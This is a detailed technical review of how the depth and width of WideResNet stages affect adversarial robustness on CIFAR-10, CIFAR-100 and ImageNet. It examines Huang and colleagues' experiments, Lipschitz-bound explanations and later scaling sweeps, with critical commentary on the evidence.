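The most robust networks in the grid combine a shorter last stage with deeper early stages, so their scores don't show which change helped. Huang and colleagues separated the two effects by varying the depth of one stage while keeping five blocks in each of the others. Removing blocks from the first or second stage steadily lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it.

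Most of these results are plotted without exact figures, but the marked networks give some bounds. Depth 5-5-1 scored at least 52.5%, and depth 5-1-5 scored 50% or less. Depths 9-5-5 and 5-9-5 did not reach 52.5%. In these runs, removing four blocks from the last stage therefore helped more than adding four to either of the other stages.

For width, they skipped the grid and went straight to single-stage changes, with widening factors of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Narrowing the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy until the factor reached 4, and going from 4 to 2 made little further difference. Narrowing the last stage had the opposite effect:

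| Width | Channels in last stage | Parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10 (WRN-34-10) | 640 | 46.16 | 87.13% | 52.04% |
| 10-10-8 | 512 | 33.80 | 87.17% | 52.62% |
| 10-10-6 | 384 | 24.10 | 86.80% | 53.57% |
| 10-10-4 | 256 | 17.05 | 87.03% | 54.28% |
| 10-10-2 | 128 | 12.66 | 86.79% | 53.95% |

This is the best evidence in the paper for a smaller last stage. Each narrower network has fewer parameters and uses fewer multiply-adds than the one before it, so extra computation can't explain the gain. Robust accuracy rose at three successive steps, which is less likely to happen by chance than one high score out of 125. Averaging the two available scores for each of the widths 10-10-4 and 10-10-10 gives a gap of 2.9 points. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.5 points, the standard error of that gap would also be 0.5 points.

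Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the narrower networks' gain in robust accuracy came from more of their correct predictions staying correct under attack. The share that stayed correct, measured as robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, rose from 59.7% at width 10-10-10 to 62.4% at width 10-10-4.

The single-stage tests also rule out the simpler explanation that any smaller network would have done better with this training recipe. This was plausible because Wu and colleagues had found a 34-layer network with a widening factor of 5 slightly more robust than WRN-34-10 under TRADES. But if overall size were the problem, narrowing the second stage should also have helped, and it did not.

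### How small the last stage can be

Removing the last stage entirely (depth 5-5-0) lowered robust accuracy to 2 points below that of WRN-34-10. This also removes the last halving of resolution, so lost capacity may not be the only reason for the drop.

Cutting both depth and width can also go too far. A network with depth 5-5-1 and width 10-10-2 scored about 52%, roughly the same as WRN-34-10 and lower than with either cut alone. Judging by its layer sizes, though, it has only 11.5 million parameters, a quarter as many as WRN-34-10.

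Huang and colleagues then paired each of the five best depths with each of the five last-stage widths in the table above. Five of the 25 combinations keep the standard width and so repeat networks from the depth grid. None of the 25 was more robust than the network with width 10-10-4 and the standard depth. The combinations reached about the same 54% but needed more computation, so the researchers chose width 10-10-4 as their design.

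This negative result is informative because the best of 25 noisy scores should be an overestimate. The result suggests that cutting depth and cutting width correct the same problem, so one cut leaves little for the other to improve. The search was narrow, though, because it combined settings that had each done well alone and never changed the widths of the first two stages. Huang, Lu and colleagues later argued that an effective rule for scaling depth and width together exists, and searched for one with many more networks.

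The results also conflict with the paper's general claim that extra parameters can improve robustness only in the shallow layers, since adding a last stage to a network without one improves robustness by at least 2 points. More accurately, the last stage of WRN-34-10 is larger than its best size, which seems to be around 128 to 256 channels when the earlier stages have 160 and 320. The table doesn't allow a more precise estimate, because the robustness of the networks with widths 10-10-2 and 10-10-4 differs by only 0.33 points.

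### Scaling width 10-10-4 up and down

Huang and colleagues next multiplied all three widening factors by the same number, γ. At γ = 2, the factors become 20-20-8. The multiply-adds below are calculated from the layer sizes.

| γ | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.31 | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 0.5 | 4.27 | 1.2 | 84.31% | 54.07% |
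| 1 | 17.05 | 4.8 | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 1.5 | 38.33 | 10.8 | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 2 | 68.12 | 19.1 | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The network at γ = 0.5 scored 2 points higher than WRN-34-10 did in the width experiment, with less than a tenth of the parameters and about 18% of the multiply-adds. But its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.31% compared with 87.13% for WRN-34-10.

Each doubling of γ added much less robust accuracy than the one before. Going from 0.25 to 0.5 added 3.17 points, the next doubling added 0.92, and the last added 0.36. The last doubling required four times the computation, and its gain is smaller than the difference between the two scores of width 10-10-4. Clean accuracy rose by a further 1.12 points in the same step, which is a better reason to use the largest network.

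There is no matching series of evenly proportioned networks. Testing a WRN-34-5, for example, would show how much of the high score at γ = 0.5 comes from the small last stage and how much from small networks doing well with this recipe.

### WRN-34-R against WRN-34-12

WRN-34-R is the largest network in the scaling series, with widths of 20-20-8. Huang and colleagues compared it with WRN-34-12, which has a similar number of parameters but needs half the multiply-adds. WRN-34-R has a narrower last stage but much wider first and second stages, so the comparison changes both at once.

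They trained both networks with the plain min-max loss, TRADES and MART on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 they also used robust self-training, which adds 500,000 images. In their AutoAttack results, "best" is the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 score and "last" is the one from the end of training.

| Dataset and method | WRN-34-12, best | WRN-34-R, best | Gain, best | Gain, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
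| CIFAR-10, plain loss | 49.18% | 50.03% | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% | 1.63 | 2.42 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 51.21% | 52.48% | 1.27 | 2.22 |
| CIFAR-10, extra images | 60.96% | 61.56% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-100, plain loss | 24.42% | 25.20% | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.85% | 25.23% | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 26.92% | 28.63% | 1.71 | 2.27 |

WRN-34-R did better in every row. Huang and colleagues put the gain at 1 to 3 points across their tests, but under AutoAttack four of the seven gains at the best checkpoint are below 1 point, and the average is 1.0.

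With the plain loss on CIFAR-10, the gain at the best checkpoint was 2.26 points under PGD-20 but only 0.85 under AutoAttack. The depth grid and the width tests used the same loss and only PGD-20, so their gains may be overstated to a similar degree. If the gain from width 10-10-4 shrank in the same proportion, about 1 point would remain. Huang and colleagues did not report an AutoAttack score for that network, although it scored higher than WRN-34-12 under PGD-20 with a quarter of the parameters and half the multiply-adds.

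The choice of checkpoint could also favour one network. Huang and colleagues describe no separate validation images, so they probably picked the best checkpoint using the test set. WRN-34-R's score of 55.35% in the scaling table equals its best-checkpoint score, which suggests that the earlier experiments also used best checkpoints. Picking checkpoints this way inflates PGD-20 scores in particular, because the checkpoints were chosen by their PGD-20 scores. The last checkpoints involve no such choice, and WRN-34-R was still ahead in all seven rows, by 1.3 points on average, so checkpoint selection affects the size of the gain but did not create it.

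The results are less consistent under a Carlini–Wagner attack, which runs PGD on a different loss. On CIFAR-100, WRN-34-R's best checkpoint did slightly worse than WRN-34-12's under this attack with all three training losses. But the attack left accuracy between 38% and 47%, while AutoAttack reduced it to between 24% and 29% on the same networks, so the AutoAttack results are more reliable here. Huang and colleagues also attribute the reversal to the Carlini–Wagner attack's weakness.

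A further test used adversarial images made with a normally trained ResNet-50. These images barely fooled either network. With the plain loss, WRN-34-R scored 0.95 points higher than WRN-34-12 under transferred PGD-20. Its lead on clean images was exactly the same, so this result adds almost nothing to the evidence on robustness.

With extra images, weight averaging improved robustness more than the change of shape did. Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-R scored 61.56%, which was 0.60 points above WRN-34-12, and adding weight averaging raised its score by another 0.98 points to 62.54%. Huang and colleagues did not train WRN-34-12 with weight averaging, so it is unclear whether the architectural gain persists when both networks use it.

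### Retraining at equal computation

Huang, Lu and colleagues retrained WRN-34-R and WRN-34-12 in 2022, using TRADES with a schedule like the original. They averaged three runs with different random seeds and included larger standard networks. For AutoAttack, they reported the standard deviation between runs as well as the mean.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
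|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 9.60 | 51.97% ± 0.09 | 25.47% ± 0.10 |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 | 19.1 | 53.23% ± 0.07 | 26.31% ± 0.03 |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 18.6 | 52.63% ± 0.18 | 26.28% ± 0.03 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 52.80% ± 0.14 | 26.12% ± 0.24 |

WRN-34-R beat WRN-34-12 by 1.26 points on CIFAR-10, close to the 1.63 points in the original TRADES experiment. This gap is many times larger than the variation between runs, so the advantage at equal parameter count is well established for this recipe. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 0.84 points, more than twice the original CIFAR-100 gap.

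WRN-46-14 needs almost as many multiply-adds as WRN-34-R, so comparing the two helps show how much of WRN-34-R's lead over WRN-34-12 comes from extra computation. On CIFAR-10, WRN-34-R leads WRN-46-14 by 0.60 points, about half its lead over WRN-34-12. With three runs of each network, the standard error of that difference is about 0.11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. WRN-34-R has about half the parameters of WRN-46-14, and it also beats WRN-70-16, which needs twice the computation.

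On CIFAR-100, however, WRN-34-R and WRN-46-14 are practically tied under AutoAttack, at 26.31% and 26.28%. WRN-34-R leads by 1.14 points under PGD-20, so the benefit again looks larger under the weaker attack. At equal computation, WRN-34-R's advantage is therefore modest on CIFAR-10 and absent on CIFAR-100, although it has many fewer parameters in both cases.

WRN-46-14 is an imperfect control because it is deeper than WRN-34-R and also has different stage proportions. In Gowal and colleagues' grid, extra depth helped at equal computation. A standard 34-layer network with about 19 billion multiply-adds, such as WRN-34-17, would better isolate the effect of the stage widths.

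### Other architectures

Huang and colleagues also reduced the last stage of three other networks to 40% of its width and trained them with the plain loss on CIFAR-10. The networks were VGG-11, a convolutional network without residual connections; DenseNet-121, which passes each layer's output to all later layers within a block; and a network found by DARTS, an automated search for architectures.

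Two rows of their results table appear to contain a copying error. The reduced DenseNet and the reduced DARTS network have identical AutoAttack and Carlini–Wagner scores, to two decimal places, at both the best and the last checkpoint, which is very unlikely for different networks. The original DenseNet and DARTS networks also share both Carlini–Wagner scores. The published conference version and the later preprint give the same figures, so comparing them doesn't show which row is correct.

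The comparison below therefore leaves out AutoAttack for those two networks. It uses GAMA, a 100-step attack that was generally stronger than PGD-20 in these tests. All scores come from the best checkpoint.

| Network | Parameters, original and reduced (millions) | Gain, PGD-20 | Gain, GAMA | Gain, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 9.23 and 5.83 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.96 and 6.00 | 0.37 | 0.44 | unclear |
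| DARTS | 6.58 and 2.53 | 0.78 | 0.20 | unclear |

All seven changes are gains, but five are smaller than the 0.71-point difference between two runs of the same WideResNet, and each network has only one reported result. The safer conclusion is that these networks lost a lot of last-stage capacity without becoming less robust. The DARTS network, for example, has 62% fewer parameters and about the same robust accuracy.

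On ImageNet, they narrowed the last stage of a ResNet-50 to 40% of its width, then enlarged the whole network to match the original's parameter count. With a fast form of adversarial training and a perturbation limit of 4/255, accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 30.48% to 31.14%, and clean accuracy rose from 55.45% to 56.63%. As with WRN-34-R, matching parameters moves weights to stages where each weight requires more multiply-adds. The 0.66-point gain under PGD-10 may come from this extra computation, and one pair of runs under a ten-step attack is not enough to show that the last stage of an ImageNet network is too large.

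## Why a smaller last stage might help

Huang and colleagues explain their result as a trade-off. Extra capacity helps a network fit the perturbed images it trains on, but it also lets the output change faster as the input changes. In their view, shrinking the last stage slows that change while the earlier stages keep enough capacity to learn. Their results don't rule out two other explanations. A smaller last stage may overfit less, or some of the gain may come from wider early stages.

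### A bound on how fast the output can change

The Lipschitz constant L of a network f is the largest rate at which its output changes with its input. It is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. If L is small, a small perturbation can't move the class scores very far.

For a single linear layer, L is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so L for a stack of layers is at most the product of their spectral norms. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses this product as the simplest upper bound, because tight bounds are hard to compute.

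Huang and colleagues then assume that the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero. A standard result on random matrices limits each layer's expected spectral norm, and multiplying over the layers gives

expected L ≤ product over j = 1, …, n of (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ

Here n is the number of layers, hⱼ₋₁ and hⱼ are the numbers of values that enter and leave layer j, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of that layer's weights.

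For example, a three-layer network might have 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 400 units each and 100 outputs, with σ = 0.05 throughout. Its first layer then contributes (10 + 20) × 0.05 = 1.5. The table shows the effect of narrowing either hidden layer to 100 units.

| Layer sizes | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Bound on L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-400-400-100 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 100-400-100-100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.25 |
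| 100-100-400-100 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Narrowing the second hidden layer halves the bound, but so does narrowing the first.

### Where the bound falls short

The convolutional version of the bound has the same problem. A layer with W input channels, W′ output channels, an m × m map and a k × k filter contributes (m√W + (m − k + 1)√W′) · σ. Cutting any stage to 40% of its channels reduces the contribution of each convolution wholly inside it to √0.4, or about 63%, of its old value. The bound therefore predicts that narrowing stage 1 or stage 2 should help, but in the experiments this lowered robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their analysis covering only the interaction between adjacent layers.

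The example also depends on σ staying at 0.05 when the width changes. He initialisation, a common way to set the starting weights of ReLU networks, uses σ = √(2/hⱼ₋₁), so wider layers get smaller weights. With that choice, the bound is 25.5 for all three networks in the table. They tie exactly because of the sizes chosen, but the contribution between two layers of equal width is always 2√2, whatever that width is.

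Training then changes the weights, so neither choice of σ necessarily describes the trained network. Huang and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption by plotting weights from blocks 1, 5 and 10 of an adversarially trained WRN-34-10. They did not include weights from the last stage (blocks 11 to 15), which is the stage the explanation is about.

Random networks are fairly well understood. For random ReLU networks of fixed depth, *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) derives bounds on the Lipschitz constant that differ only by a factor logarithmic in the width. Networks are much harder to analyze after adversarial training.

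Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, dispute the general claim that width makes networks less stable. They studied fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, and bounded the average change in output under random perturbations. With He initialisation, their bound first rises with width, then falls and levels off. The change they measured on MNIST also rose and then fell as they widened the layers from 16 to 16,384 units. The case for a smaller last stage therefore can't rest on a general rule that width reduces stability. A wide last stage could still be harmful, because random perturbations are much milder than PGD and these networks had no adversarial training.

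Other theory suggests that robust networks need more parameters. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke that, under certain assumptions about the data, fitting n noisy examples of dimension d with a bounded Lipschitz constant takes far more than n × d parameters. For CIFAR-10, n × d is about 154 million, more than three times the size of WRN-34-10. The theorem doesn't contradict the bound of Huang and colleagues, because it concerns the lowest constant a network of a given size can reach while fitting its data, whereas their bound is an upper limit for random weights. But it does make it unsafe to assume that fewer parameters generally mean a smaller constant.

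More and colleagues connect such results to robustness on new images. In their version for arbitrary data, the constant must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), which is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10. Neither result distinguishes between early and late layers.

### Measurements on trained networks

Huang and colleagues also measured how much trained networks change under attack. Their empirical Lipschitz constant is the average, over the test images, of

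max over x′ of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

where PGD-20 searches for x′ within the perturbation limit. The numerator adds up the absolute changes in all the outputs. If an attack uses the full limit of 8/255 and the ten class scores change by a total of 3, the ratio for that image is about 96.

They paired this with the perturbation stability of Wu and colleagues, the share of images whose predicted class no allowed perturbation can change. Reducing the last stage lowered the empirical constant of the whole network and raised its stability, more clearly for width than for depth. Reducing the early stages had different effects:

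| Change | Constant of that stage's blocks | Constant of the whole network | Perturbation stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower stage 1 | lower | not consistently lower | lower |
| Narrower stage 2 | lower | lower | lower |
| Narrower last stage | not reported separately | lower | higher |

The stage 2 result fits the explanation least well. The network's output became less sensitive by this measure, yet its predictions became easier to change. One possible reason is that the constant depends on the scale of the class scores. Halving all the scores halves the constant without changing any prediction, so a network can get a lower constant simply by being less confident. Robustness depends on how far the scores can move compared with the gap between the top two classes. Huang and colleagues did not report that gap.

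The block-by-block measurements have a similar weakness. The constant rose from block to block within each stage and dropped at the start of the next. But the numerator is a sum over all of a block's output values, and in WRN-34-10 the number of values halves from 163,840 in stage 1 to 81,920 in stage 2, then halves again in stage 3. The sum would therefore drop at the start of each new stage even if every value changed by the same amount.

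This also affects the comparison of WRN-34-R with WRN-34-12. Huang and colleagues found higher constants in the first two stages of WRN-34-R and a lower one in the last, and suggest that the last stage cancels the extra sensitivity because it is closest to the output. But WRN-34-R has 67% more channels than WRN-34-12 in the first two stages and 33% fewer in the last, so the constants would differ in the same direction even if each value changed by the same amount in both networks. The constant for the whole network is a fairer comparison because both networks output ten class scores, and it was lower for WRN-34-R.

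Perturbation stability avoids the problem of scale, but it only restates the gain in robust accuracy without explaining its cause. Narrowing the last stage hardly changed clean accuracy, so the gain in robust accuracy already meant that more correct predictions were stable.

Stability can also mislead when clean accuracy changes. At a quarter of the standard width (γ = 0.25), the reduced design was more stable than at full width, although its robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 4.1 points lower. The additional stable images must therefore be ones that the small network misclassifies both with and without the attack. Among images classified correctly without an attack, the share still classified correctly under PGD-20 stayed between 62.8% and 64.1% as the parameter count grew 64-fold. These figures show little sign of the trade-off between capacity and sensitivity.

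### Less robust overfitting

The last stage of WRN-34-10 holds three quarters of the weights, so the network may memorise its training images there. If shrinking this stage reduces robust overfitting, robust accuracy should fall less between the best checkpoint and the final one. The drops below come from the AutoAttack scores of Huang and colleagues.

| Dataset and method | Drop, WRN-34-12 | Drop, WRN-34-R |
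|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain loss | 3.12 points | 3.28 points |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 3.35 | 2.56 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 3.53 | 2.58 |
| CIFAR-10, extra images | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-100, plain loss | 2.15 | 2.48 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 3.59 | 3.03 |

WRN-34-R overfitted less with TRADES and MART but slightly more with the plain loss on both datasets. The depth and width searches used the plain loss, so less overfitting late in training can't be the general explanation. With extra images, both networks showed almost no drop, and WRN-34-R still led by 0.6 points.

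WRN-34-R is a poor test of this idea, though, because its early stages are much wider than those of WRN-34-12. The VGG, DenseNet and DARTS networks are better tests, since only their last stage shrank. All three overfitted less after the change, even with the plain loss. The drop in accuracy under the GAMA attack from the best checkpoint to the last shrank from 2.06 to 1.60 points for VGG-11, from 2.40 to 2.07 for DenseNet-121 and from 4.22 to 2.23 for the DARTS network. The DARTS network gained only 0.20 points at its best checkpoint but 2.19 at its last, so nearly all of its benefit came from overfitting less. These are single runs, but they support the overfitting explanation more than the WideResNet results do.

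Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization*, tested the role of late layers more directly. During adversarial training of a PreActResNet-18, a residual network with four stages, they reset half the weights in one part of the network to random values, then continued training. Resetting weights in either of the last two stages narrowed the gap between training and test robustness. Resetting weights in early layers often lowered test robustness and did little to narrow the gap.

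They conclude that late layers memorise and early layers learn more general features. Their experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a layer's position from that of its size, because the last stage of this network has 57 times as many convolution weights as the first. Resetting half of each stage therefore erases far more weights in the last. This matters less for the question of the last stage, since Huang and colleagues reduced that stage's size.

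Ramkumar and colleagues built a training method on this finding. It resets 3.5% of the weights in the last two stages every five epochs, starting shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy against AutoAttack was 51.37% at the best checkpoint and 51.28% at the last, compared with 49.92% and 43.82% for ordinary weight averaging. The method also keeps an averaged copy of the network and penalises disagreement with it, so the resets account for only part of the improvement.

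Overfitting and sensitivity may be part of the same process. Wu and colleagues found that perturbation stability falls during training, and they attribute robust overfitting mainly to this fall, not to worse performance on clean images. A last stage that memorises less could therefore also keep predictions stable. But the drop between checkpoints can't explain a lead that already exists at the best checkpoint. Testing whether better generalisation explains that lead would require robust accuracy on the training images at the same checkpoint, which Huang and colleagues did not report.

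### Wider early stages

Several studies suggest that early layers matter most for robustness. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) added adversarial noise to different hidden layers of a VGG-16 during training and found that the shallow layers contributed more than the deep ones. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021), conventional retraining of just the first two modules of a robust CIFAR-10 network removed its robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the later modules of a ResNet-50 became more important. The paper attributes this partly to those modules holding most of the parameters.

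*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) reports that shallow layers develop robust configurations early in ordinary training and later lose them. It concerns natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, so it is only indirect evidence about adversarial training. None of these studies varied layer size. Robustness could depend heavily on what the early layers learn without requiring more channels there or fewer in the last stage.

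The width experiments of Huang and colleagues separate the two changes better. Reducing the widths from 10-10-10 to 10-10-4 left the first two stages unchanged and raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.24 points, so a gain does not require wider early stages. The 10-10-4 network also scored at least 1.2 points higher than WRN-34-12, whose early stages are 20% wider and whose last stage has three times as many channels.

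Extra capacity in the early stages may still improve robustness. With a single block in the last stage, going from depth 7-5-1 to 9-7-1 raised the PGD-20 score by 1.1 points, though it also increased computation by a third. The single-stage width tests never went above a factor of 10, so they show that narrowing the early stages hurts robustness, but not whether widening them further helps. Doubling all three width factors from 10-10-4 to 20-20-8 added only 0.36 points, some of which may have come from the wider last stage.

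WRN-34-R's lead over WRN-34-12 under AutoAttack could thus come from its wider early stages, its smaller last stage, or both. Two networks that Huang and colleagues did not train would help separate these effects: one with widths 12-12-8, which combines the early stages of WRN-34-12 with the last stage of WRN-34-R, and one with widths 20-20-12, which combines the early stages of WRN-34-R with the last stage of WRN-34-12. If the smaller last stage alone were responsible, 12-12-8 would match WRN-34-R and 20-20-12 would not.

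## A sweep of 855 networks and the depth-to-width ratio at equal computation

The width settings 12-12-8 and 20-20-12 appear in a much larger search by Huang, Lu and colleagues. They trained 855 networks, covering every combination of seven depths per stage and every combination of eight widths per stage. They published the scores only as plots, so individual networks can't be compared, but the plots show which allocations tended to do well. In a second experiment, they held computation fixed and varied the ratio of total depth to total width.

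### The two sweeps

In the depth sweep, each stage had 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 or 11 blocks. This gives 7³ = 343 networks with 16 to 70 layers. In the width sweep, each stage had a widening factor of 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 or 20, which gives 8³ = 512 networks. Neither sweep changed depth and width together.

All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, using a penalty weight of 6 and PGD-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The number of epochs, learning-rate cuts and weight decay were the same as in the 2021 search by Huang and colleagues, which used the plain min-max loss.

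The plotted scores come from a 40-step Carlini–Wagner attack (CW-40), which is weaker than AutoAttack. Huang, Lu and colleagues ran both attacks on five WideResNets. CW-40 gave scores 1.5 to 1.7 points higher each time, and the networks ranked in the same order. The gap between the attacks varies more for other kinds of block. AdvRush and RACL, two networks from automated architecture searches, scored 53.27% and 53.22% under CW-40 but 52.90% and 51.37% under AutoAttack.

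### Total size is a weak guide

The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how well size predicts robustness. It is the share of network pairs in which the larger network is more robust, minus the share in which it is less robust. A value of 1 means that the larger network is always more robust, and 0 means that size does not predict which network is more robust.

For total depth, τ was 0.561, so the deeper of two networks was more robust about 78% of the time, ignoring ties. For total width, τ was 0.220, so the wider network was more robust about 61% of the time. Huang, Lu and colleagues describe these results as "no substantial correlations", which is reasonable for width but not for depth. If depth had no relation to robustness, a τ from 343 networks would typically fall within about 0.04 of zero.

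The low figure for width is more surprising because the width sweep covered a much larger range of computation. Raising the width factor in every stage from 4 to 20 increases the multiply-adds about 25-fold, while going from 2 to 11 blocks increases them about 5.5-fold. One likely reason for the low figure is that widening the last stage adds to the total but may not help.

The fixed TRADES penalty may also have made the wide networks less robust than they could have been. Wu and colleagues tested 34-layer networks with penalty weights of 6, 12 and 18. Choosing the best weight instead of 6 raised accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack by 0.14 points at a widening factor of 5 and by 0.55 points at a factor of 10. A sweep that keeps the weight at 6 could therefore understate the benefit of widening from 5 to 10 by about 0.4 points, and perhaps by more at a factor of 20.

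Networks with similar computation also differed in robustness, which is the main reason to look at how computation is allocated. Nearly all the plotted scores lie between about 51% and 54%, so networks with the same computation can't differ by much more than 3 points. That is still large compared with the effect of size in standard networks. WRN-70-16 uses more than seven times the computation of WRN-28-10 but scored only 1.37 points higher under CW-40.

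The 2021 depth grid had a wider spread, probably because it included networks with a single block in an early stage. The new sweep had at least two blocks in every stage.

### How the best networks divided their blocks and channels

Huang, Lu and colleagues next grouped the networks by total depth or total width and ranked the networks within each group by robustness. In the depth sweep, the most robust networks had similar numbers of blocks in the first two stages and fewer in the last, while the least robust had most of their blocks in the last stage. In the width sweep, the most robust networks had a small width factor in the last stage and larger factors in the others, especially the second, while the least robust had a wide last stage and a narrow second one.

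Averaging over the top-ranked networks gave two simple rules:

- blocks in the ratio 2:2:1;
- widening factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1.

Under the second rule, the last stage still has twice as many channels as the first. The base channel counts double from stage to stage, so the channels are in the ratio 2:5:4.

Differences in computation do not explain these rankings. Networks with equal total depth require almost the same computation however their blocks are divided. Computation varies more among networks with equal total width, but good and bad allocations can still require similar amounts. With four blocks per stage, for example, widths 12-14-4 require 6.2 billion multiply-adds and widths 12-4-14 require 6.0 billion. The first network follows the recommended pattern and has 21 million parameters, while the second goes against it and has 55 million.

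The results largely agree with those from 2021, despite a different loss and attack:

| | 2021 search | 2022 sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | plain min-max | TRADES |
| Attack | PGD-20 | CW-40 |
| Blocks tried per stage | 1 to 9 | 2 to 11 |
| Widening factors tried | 2 to 10, one stage at a time | 4 to 20, all combinations |
| Preferred depth | 9-7-1 | 2:2:1 |
| Preferred width | 10-10-4 | 2:2.5:1 |

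Both width rules set the last stage's widening factor at 40% of the second's. They differ on the first stage, whose widening factor is slightly smaller than the second's under the newer rule. The newer sweep also included early stages with widening factors above 10, which the single-stage tests of 2021 did not.

The depth rules differ more. The 2021 grid favoured a single block in the last stage, while 2:2:1 gives that stage a fifth of all the blocks. The new sweep couldn't reproduce the earlier result exactly because its smallest last stage had two blocks. Averaging also tends to produce moderate proportions, and the average of several good allocations may not be the best allocation.

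### Depth against width at a fixed budget

The sweeps show how to divide a given number of blocks or channels among the stages, but not how many of each a network should have. For this, Huang, Lu and colleagues defined the depth ratio

r = ΣD / (ΣD + ΣW)

where ΣD is the total number of blocks and ΣW is the sum of the three widening factors. A larger r means a deeper, narrower network. They kept the stage proportions at 2:2:1 and 2:2.5:1, fixed the computation at either 5 or 20 billion multiply-adds, and varied r from 0.3 to just under 0.95.

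At both budgets, robust accuracy rose until r reached about 0.7 and then fell quickly. The table gives approximate network shapes for some of these ratios at the smaller budget, calculated from the computation each block requires.

| r | Total blocks | Total of widening factors | Layers | Activations relative to r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 | 26 | 27 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 44 | 1.3 |
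| 0.7 | 35 | 15 | 74 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 86 | 10 | 176 | 2.8 |

Because the stage proportions stay the same, networks with equal computation also have nearly equal parameter counts, so neither computation nor parameter count can explain the rise or the fall. Their activations differ, however, so their memory use does too.

The position of the peak is less certain because it comes from a curve fitted to the scores, and the researchers describe it as approximate. The plotted range is about 3 points at the smaller budget and 2 points at the larger one, so networks near the peak probably differ by only a few tenths of a point. The researchers do not explain why scores fall beyond 0.7. A network at r = 0.9 has widening factors of about 3.5, 4.3 and 1.7, so it may have too few channels, or it may be harder to train.

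The fixed TRADES penalty could affect this experiment too. With 20 billion multiply-adds, a ratio of 0.3 requires a widening factor of about 19 in the second stage, compared with 11 at a ratio of 0.7. If wider networks need a larger penalty, part of the rise between those ratios comes from the fixed penalty.

### Where the standard networks fall

Most familiar WideResNets have ratios far below 0.7:

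| Network | ΣD | ΣW | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-20 | 12 | 60 | 0.17 |
| WRN-34-R | 15 | 48 | 0.24 |
| WRN-28-10 | 12 | 30 | 0.29 |
| WRN-46-15 | 21 | 45 | 0.32 |
| WRN-70-16 | 33 | 48 | 0.41 |
| WRN-82-8 | 39 | 24 | 0.62 |
| WRN-A1 (the smallest scaled network) | 35 | 15 | 0.70 |

All twelve networks in Gowal and colleagues' grid have ratios of 0.41 or less, where the curve is still rising. The two networks closest in computation, WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20, each need about 21 billion multiply-adds, close to the larger budget here, and the deeper one did better. The two experiments therefore support each other, although the grid used stages of equal depth, a different loss and a stronger set of attacks.

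A ratio of 0.7 may not be best for networks with even stages. Huang, Lu and colleagues varied the ratio only in networks with their uneven proportions, and they tested no even network near the peak, such as WRN-76-5. WRN-82-8, the smaller record model of Bartoldson and colleagues, is fairly close to that ratio, but its extra training data could account for its success.

### What a ratio of 0.7 means

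The ratio adds two quantities with different units, so its value depends on how each is counted. WRN-A1 has 35 blocks and a total widening factor of 15, which gives 35 / (35 + 15) = 0.70. By convention, a widening factor of 1 means 16 channels in the first stage. If it meant 8, the same network would have a total factor of 30 and a ratio of 0.54. Keeping the 16-channel base but counting the two 3×3 convolutions in each block separately would give 70 / (70 + 15) = 0.82.

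A ratio of 0.7 therefore does not mean that 70% of a network's capacity or computation should go into depth. Applying the ratio to another family of networks requires deciding what counts as a block and what counts as a unit of width.

The way the best shape changes with size under this rule doesn't depend on units. Keeping r constant means increasing depth and width by the same factor. Computation grows in proportion to depth and to the square of width, so doubling both takes about eight times the computation. Each time computation doubles, depth and width should therefore each grow by about 26%. The evidence for keeping r constant is that the best value was near 0.7 at both budgets, which differ by a factor of four.

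### The scaled WideResNets, WRN-A1 to WRN-A4

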